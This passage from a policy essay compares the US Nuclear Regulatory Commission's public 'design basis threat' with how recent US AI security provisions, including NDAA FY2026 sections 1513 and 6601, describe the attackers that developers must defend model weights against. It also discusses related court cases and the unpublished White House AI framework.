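If the AI Office set such a minimum, it would do for AI what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done for nuclear plants since 1977. The NRC publishes a description of an attacker, called the design basis threat, and plant operators must be able to defend against that attacker with "high assurance". In 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the description. In 2025, Congress addressed the theft of AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which describes attackers in two quite different ways.

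### A list for the regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the NRC to license a nuclear plant only if it will give the public "adequate protection". Congress left the phrase undefined, much as the EU later did with "adequate" cybersecurity, and courts let the NRC work out its meaning case by case. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted this history in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) and noted that the NRC began describing an attacker "wholly of its own accord". The NRC's first description covered individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and possibly some inside information. In 1994 it added a vehicle bomb, after an intruder got into a plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center.

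After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC again required plants to withstand a stronger attacker, this time through unpublished orders. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully changed its rule without a public procedure. The case ended when the NRC agreed to hold one.

Section 651 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, codified as U.S. Congress' *Design basis threat rulemaking*, then gave the NRC 18 months to revise the design basis threat and listed twelve factors to consider. Many of them describe attackers or their methods, including several coordinated teams with many members, accomplices among the staff, people with "sophisticated knowledge of facility operations", suicide attacks, large explosives, cyber threats, and attacks from the air.

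The NRC had to consider each factor but didn't have to adopt any of them. It adopted most but rejected attacks from the air. The Ninth Circuit later agreed that Congress could not have meant the list as "a sort of shopping list of threats to include wholesale".

Congress required a specialist regulator, the NRC, to choose the attacker and to explain publicly why it had left anything out. The NRC answered 919 comments, most of them about aircraft. A legislature that knew little about hacking could have done the same for AI by listing criminal syndicates, disloyal staff and foreign intelligence services, and requiring an agency to rule on each. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor reason to leave attackers out of a law, provided there is an agency that can take on the task.

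### A public attacker with private numbers

The current rule, NRC's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes the attackers in some detail. They are well trained, with military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons, and may arrive by land or water. Someone inside the plant may give them information, disable the alarms or join the fighting. They may come as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances, and a vehicle bomb may go off at the same time.

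The NRC keeps the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb in "adversary characteristics documents", separate from the public rule, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. When intelligence about terrorists changes, it can update these documents without rewriting the rule, as long as the new details fit the rule's public description.

This arrangement addresses concerns about both secrecy and obsolescence. A legislature could publish the kind of attacker and let an agency keep the figures in a restricted annex. An AI law might need less secrecy than the nuclear rules. The NRC won't disclose how many gunmen its operators must beat, but RAND has already published headcounts and budgets for its five classes of attacker.

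The NRC was more open about its method. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the document that accompanied the revised rule, explained that staff had studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones, and had consulted intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Some members of the public wanted the NRC to assume at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that the government's own reports were inconsistent about whether those hijackings were one attack or four, and it did not disclose the number it had chosen.

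Other commenters called this a secret rulemaking, because the NRC could change what operators had to withstand without telling anyone else. The NRC answered that the restricted documents were only guidance and that the public rule contained every legal requirement. But operators would presumably find it hard to ignore the restricted figures, because the NRC approves each plant's security plan and tests plants with mock attacks.

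The NRC also drew a complaint for showing drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group whose representatives had clearance, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the public. The NRC said it had received no private comments on the rule. Even if that was true, the industry knew which attacker the government had in mind, while the industry's critics had to guess. A restricted annex to an AI law would create the same imbalance, and lobbying over its figures would leave even less of a public record than the lobbying over SB 53 or the EU's Code.

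All three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel found the secrecy lawful because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows the NRC to withhold security information. A state that wanted a secret annex for AI would need a similar provision, and staff with security clearances to write the annex. State officials can get clearance, as some in New Jersey and Illinois did, but those officials used it to read a federal agency's work rather than to produce their own.

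The nuclear rule describes the gunmen at length, but its entire entry on hackers is "A cyber attack." The NRC added it in 2007, partly because a commenter asked for it, and did not specify the attacker's skills, resources or accomplices. The restricted documents may well be more specific. But the public text, the best American example of a regulator describing an attacker, contains almost nothing about the kind of attacker most likely to steal a model.

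### Sparing operators from enemies of the United States

NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.13, exempts nuclear operators from having to design a plant to resist attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor wrote the rule when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The agency reasoned that no operator could practically build a reactor to survive the full range of modern weapons, and that defending against them was the job of the armed forces. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

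The 1967 rule is a weaker precedent than it first appears for a law that excuses AI developers from stopping foreign spies, because the NRC has rejected a broad reading of it. When the NRC required barriers against vehicle bombs in 1994, nuclear companies argued that the rule excused them. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that building a barrier was far more practical than stopping a missile.

Companies raised the rule again before the 2007 revision. The NRC replied that the design basis threat "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries". It focuses on what the attackers can do, so a team of trained saboteurs with rifles and a truck bomb fits the description whether or not a government sent it.

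The NRC set the limit at attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". It put hijacked airliners beyond that limit because shooting one down takes weapons that only the military may use. About 820 commenters wanted operators to build "beamhenges" (rings of steel beams and cables that would stop a plane before it reached the reactor) or something similar. The NRC refused, relying instead on the military and airport security to stop the plane, and on measures at each plant to limit the damage if they failed.

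Public Citizen, the state of New York, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local Californian group, challenged this decision in the Ninth Circuit. They argued that the word "reasonably" brought in cost, which the NRC may not consider when it decides how much protection is adequate. The court rejected the challenge in 2009. It found that the limit reflected feasibility and a sensible division of work between companies and government, and that relying on other agencies to deal with a risk was not the same as ignoring it.

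Judge Sidney Thomas accepted the private-force test but dissented on aircraft. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies to show that a crash was unlikely to damage a reactor and release dangerous radiation. Thomas objected that this contradicted every study in the record, including some the NRC had commissioned. According to one of them, even a light aircraft could cause a meltdown if it hit a control building. When an agency's evidence is restricted, outsiders struggle to tell whether it excluded an attacker because others would stop the attack or because including that attacker would have been awkward.

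### What a private company can be expected to stop

A similar test for AI would depend on which intruders a private developer can reasonably be expected to keep out. Those would surely include criminal syndicates, but probably not the top-priority state operations that RAND describes, with a thousand people and a billion dollars. The hard case is the standard state operation between them, with a hundred people and a year to work.

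The NRC's reason for excluding aircraft is a weak basis for excusing developers from stopping a patient state, though some think no company can keep one out. A power company can't legally buy air-defence missiles, but a developer can buy encryption, isolated networks and thorough background checks. RAND's account of what SL4 requires suggests that the main obstacles are expense, inconvenience and slower work. If regulators had to ignore cost, as the NRC must when it sets adequate protection, most of the case for excusing developers from SL4 would disappear. But ignoring cost would be unwise, because a developer too expensive to run would have nothing worth protecting.

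The Ninth Circuit accepted the gap in the nuclear rule partly because air marshals, reinforced cockpit doors and fighter patrols helped protect against aircraft attacks. The NRC had also rehearsed such an attack with the Pentagon, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. If a legislature excuses AI developers from stopping spies because the government will do it, the legislature should be able to name the agency responsible. The federal government offers most developers only advice.

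The nuclear rule also has a second line of defence that AI lacks. Operators may still be able to cool the core and prevent a release of radiation after a plane hits a plant, but a developer can't get back a copy of a model's weights that a spy has taken.

Model weights are also easy to carry. The NRC has a separate design basis threat for the theft of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. In 2005 it relaxed some of the related rules for four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at the Catawba plant, partly because each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives or can be sent over a network, so a regulator that reasoned like the NRC would be stricter about theft from a developer than about theft from Catawba.

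A regulator can excuse private companies from an impossible task and still specify the attacker in its rule. The NRC did this by describing the strongest attacker that operators must beat and leaving anything stronger to the government. This does not mean that the 1967 rule was a mistake, or that AI developers should have to stop every state.

### Security for models the military buys

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reprinted as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover physical security as well as cybersecurity. It protects source code, data and details of training methods along with model weights, which is more than California's or New York's law covers.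 Ferraro calls the provision "an important first" in *CMMC for AI*, a law firm's guide to it.

The state laws don't specify how capable an attacker developers must withstand, and neither does the paragraph of section 1513 headed "Highly capable cyber threat actors". In its text, "highly capable" describes the AI, and the framework must give priority to the most capable systems "that may be of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The next paragraph requires protection against the threat actors "described in subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) doesn't describe them, and the term "cyber threat actors" alone includes unskilled attackers.

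This looks like a drafting accident. An earlier version may have described the attackers, or the drafters may have thought the heading was enough. Courts sometimes use a heading to clear up an ambiguity, so a contractor would be rash to plan only for amateurs. But anyone who read the heading alone would wrongly think that Congress had specified the attacker.

Congress did specify how strong the protection must be. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and other sensitive work. Foreign intelligence services are the obvious attackers of such systems, so the comparison implies protection against a very capable attacker without naming one. The standard will also stay up to date if the government keeps improving its own defences.

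How demanding the framework is depends on the Secretary, who decides which models need the strictest tier and what counts as "similar". The framework must draw on NIST's 800 series publications where feasible. These include the guide from which SB 1047's drafters took their definition of an advanced persistent threat, so the Secretary already has a description of a skilled attacker. The Secretary must also use "risk assessments and threat reporting" to set priorities, and can presumably consult classified intelligence to do this.

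The Secretary also has a reason to be lenient. Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. The department must also seek to work with industry on the framework, and tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's role. Contractors can argue at every stage that a defence would slow them down too much. The Secretary had to give the congressional defence committees a progress report by mid-June 2026.

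Section 1513 is a limited precedent for regulating developers in general, because the Pentagon is a customer and a company that dislikes its conditions can decline the contract. A statute that applied the same tier to every frontier developer would not give them that choice, and would be harder to pass. But a model sold to the Pentagon may have the same weights as the model sold to everyone else, in which case securing them for the military would also protect the developer's civilian business.

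### From "highly resourced actors" to "nation-state adversaries"

The act's other provision on AI theft began in the House of Representatives as U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in June 2025. It would have required the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft, and it defined the thieves as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". A Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), followed in November with nearly the same definition. The version that became law is section 6601 of the defence act, reprinted as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

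| Text | Attackers | What it requires | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, June 2025 | "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors" | NSA writes a playbook | Optional annex, with a part that companies can read |
| Senate bill, November 2025 | The same, with "foreign threat actors" in the main duty | NSA writes guidance | Optional annex, plus secret briefings for service providers |
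| Section 6601, enacted | "nation-state adversaries" | NSA writes guidance | NSA may share the guidance at either level |
| Section 1513, enacted | "cyber threat actors" | Contractors follow the Secretary's framework | Not mentioned |

The sponsors openly named foreign governments as the problem. LaHood, who introduced the House bill, wanted to stop "our foreign adversaries" from stealing American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*. Another sponsor, Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said in a statement that "the U.S. must win the AI race", as MeriTalk reported. Senator Young made much the same case for the Senate bill, warning in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that adversaries were racing to "steal and exploit" AI systems. When a Senate committee approved its draft of the procurement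 framework in July 2025, a statement on the defence bill described "an axis of aggressors comprised of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea", according to Friedman (2025), *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*.

Congress dropped "other highly resourced actors", which covered rich criminal groups and unscrupulous rival companies, and kept foreign governments. Diplomatic caution would have led it to do the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the NSA works mainly on foreign governments, so a provision about its work concentrates on them.

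The House bill's drafters also seem to have known RAND's report. The bill would have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors". RAND runs such centres and had published a study of this kind a year earlier. The NSA would also have had to identify "levels of security" that would need substantial government help, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government facility.

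Section 6601 contains neither requirement. That is a pity, because the NSA's answer would have helped to show where a private developer's responsibility should end. The House sponsors had been careful not to turn that answer into regulation, and their bill provided that nothing in the paragraph on security levels authorised "any regulatory or enforcement action". When commenters asked the NRC to draw a similar line between a nuclear operator's duties and the government's, it replied that fixed boundaries were "neither possible nor desirable".

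Section 6601 also doesn't define "nation-state adversaries," so the NSA will have to decide which state operations its guidance should address. The agency may publish the guidance or share it in classified form with companies it considers appropriate, so it can discuss foreign capabilities frankly with those that have clearance.

But no company has to follow the guidance. Congress named foreign states in the provision requesting advice but did not describe the attacker in the provision that binds contractors. I think it is more likely that different people wrote the two provisions for different purposes than that Congress was reluctant to order companies to withstand a state.

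Section 1513 is one of the cybersecurity provisions in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 6601 is in the Intelligence Authorization Act, a separate division of the same law.

### Lists of countries, and what a state may say

Federal law often identifies adversaries by nationality. The 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban defined a "foreign adversary country" as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The fiscal 2026 defence act similarly stops people in "covered nations" from accessing sensitive military cloud systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the act also restricts American investment in AI in "countries of concern" and bans the military from acquiring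 certain foreign AI.

Such lists identify whom to exclude from a market or a computer system. They help little in deciding how strong a defence must be, because North Korea and China may have very different abilities, and a criminal gang's nationality is irrelevant.

American states have less freedom to make lists of this kind because the US Constitution gives foreign affairs mainly to the federal government. The EU is constrained instead by a treaty that leaves national security to its member countries. Two US Supreme Court cases show how far states can go.

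In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted the state's purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions on Burma and given the president discretion to adjust them. Massachusetts shared the federal government's aim, but its law was stricter and less flexible, and it weakened the president's bargaining position.

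*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI laws because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to publish information about policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The president had agreed with Germany and other countries to handle such claims through a voluntary international commission. The court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the president's policy.

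Neither case would stop a state from naming a capability level. A law that required developers to withstand "a group of ten experienced professionals with a million dollars" would not punish a country, restrict foreign trade or contradict an agreement with another government. It would regulate the security of companies doing business in the state, as data-security laws have done for decades. The law could even refer to "state intelligence services" without accusing any particular country.

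A state law that listed China and Russia would be riskier. A company could argue that the state was deciding for itself which countries were hostile, and that its list might come to conflict with the president's policy. But the argument might fail, because a duty to keep out hackers is very different from a boycott.

A company could make a cleverer challenge by citing the deference to voluntary arrangements in *Garamendi*. Congress asked the NSA for guidance on nation-state hackers but didn't require developers to follow it, so the company might claim that a mandatory standard set by a US state interferes with a deliberate federal choice. But the arrangement in *Garamendi* came from the president's agreements with foreign governments. NSA guidance is advice to American organisations, and section 6601 does not prohibit states from requiring more. States have more reason to worry that Congress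 will override their AI laws directly, which it could do whether or not those laws mentioned an attacker.

The two cases therefore give a state a reason to describe attackers by what they can do, as the NRC does, but no good reason to leave attackers out of its law.

### Washington's unpublished framework

Since then the federal government has moved towards voluntary arrangements with the companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's instructions to protect the government's own networks. The order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but declined to publish it.

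In September a coalition asked the president to release the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the framework "must be public" and objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were also unhappy, and that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

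The NRC keeps some details of its nuclear rule secret but publishes a general description of the attacker. Anyone can read that a plant must withstand trained attackers with automatic weapons and inside help, and can object that the description omits aircraft. By contrast, the public can't see whether the White House framework describes an attacker in detail or doesn't mention one, so people can't debate its contents. Keeping this much secret goes well beyond protecting intelligence about what foreign hackers can do.

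More of the government's expectations may soon be in writing. On 29 September 2026, the president and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

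The commitments on safety teams and auditors don't set a standard of security or specify an attacker. The January standards could do both. An auditor judging whether a company's controls are good enough will need to know whom they should keep out, and if the standards don't specify this, the company or the auditor will have to decide. Because the companies joined the accord voluntarily, the government can't easily require them to withstand an attacker they reject, but it could at least ask each company to name one, as the EU's Code does.

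Bills in Congress are no more specific about attackers so far. In its summary of one, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, the House Science Committee promises "secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI technologies" and better coordination between government and industry, but doesn't mention attackers. The Frontier Act's duty to report any theft of weights would produce evidence about attackers, but it doesn't establish which ones a developer must be able to stop.

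Trahan, a sponsor of the Frontier Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. The NRC, a civilian agency, has reviewed classified intelligence about attackers since 1979 and written public rules based on it. That record counts against one argument officials could make for leaving AI governance with the national security agencies, which is that only those agencies know what foreign hackers can do.
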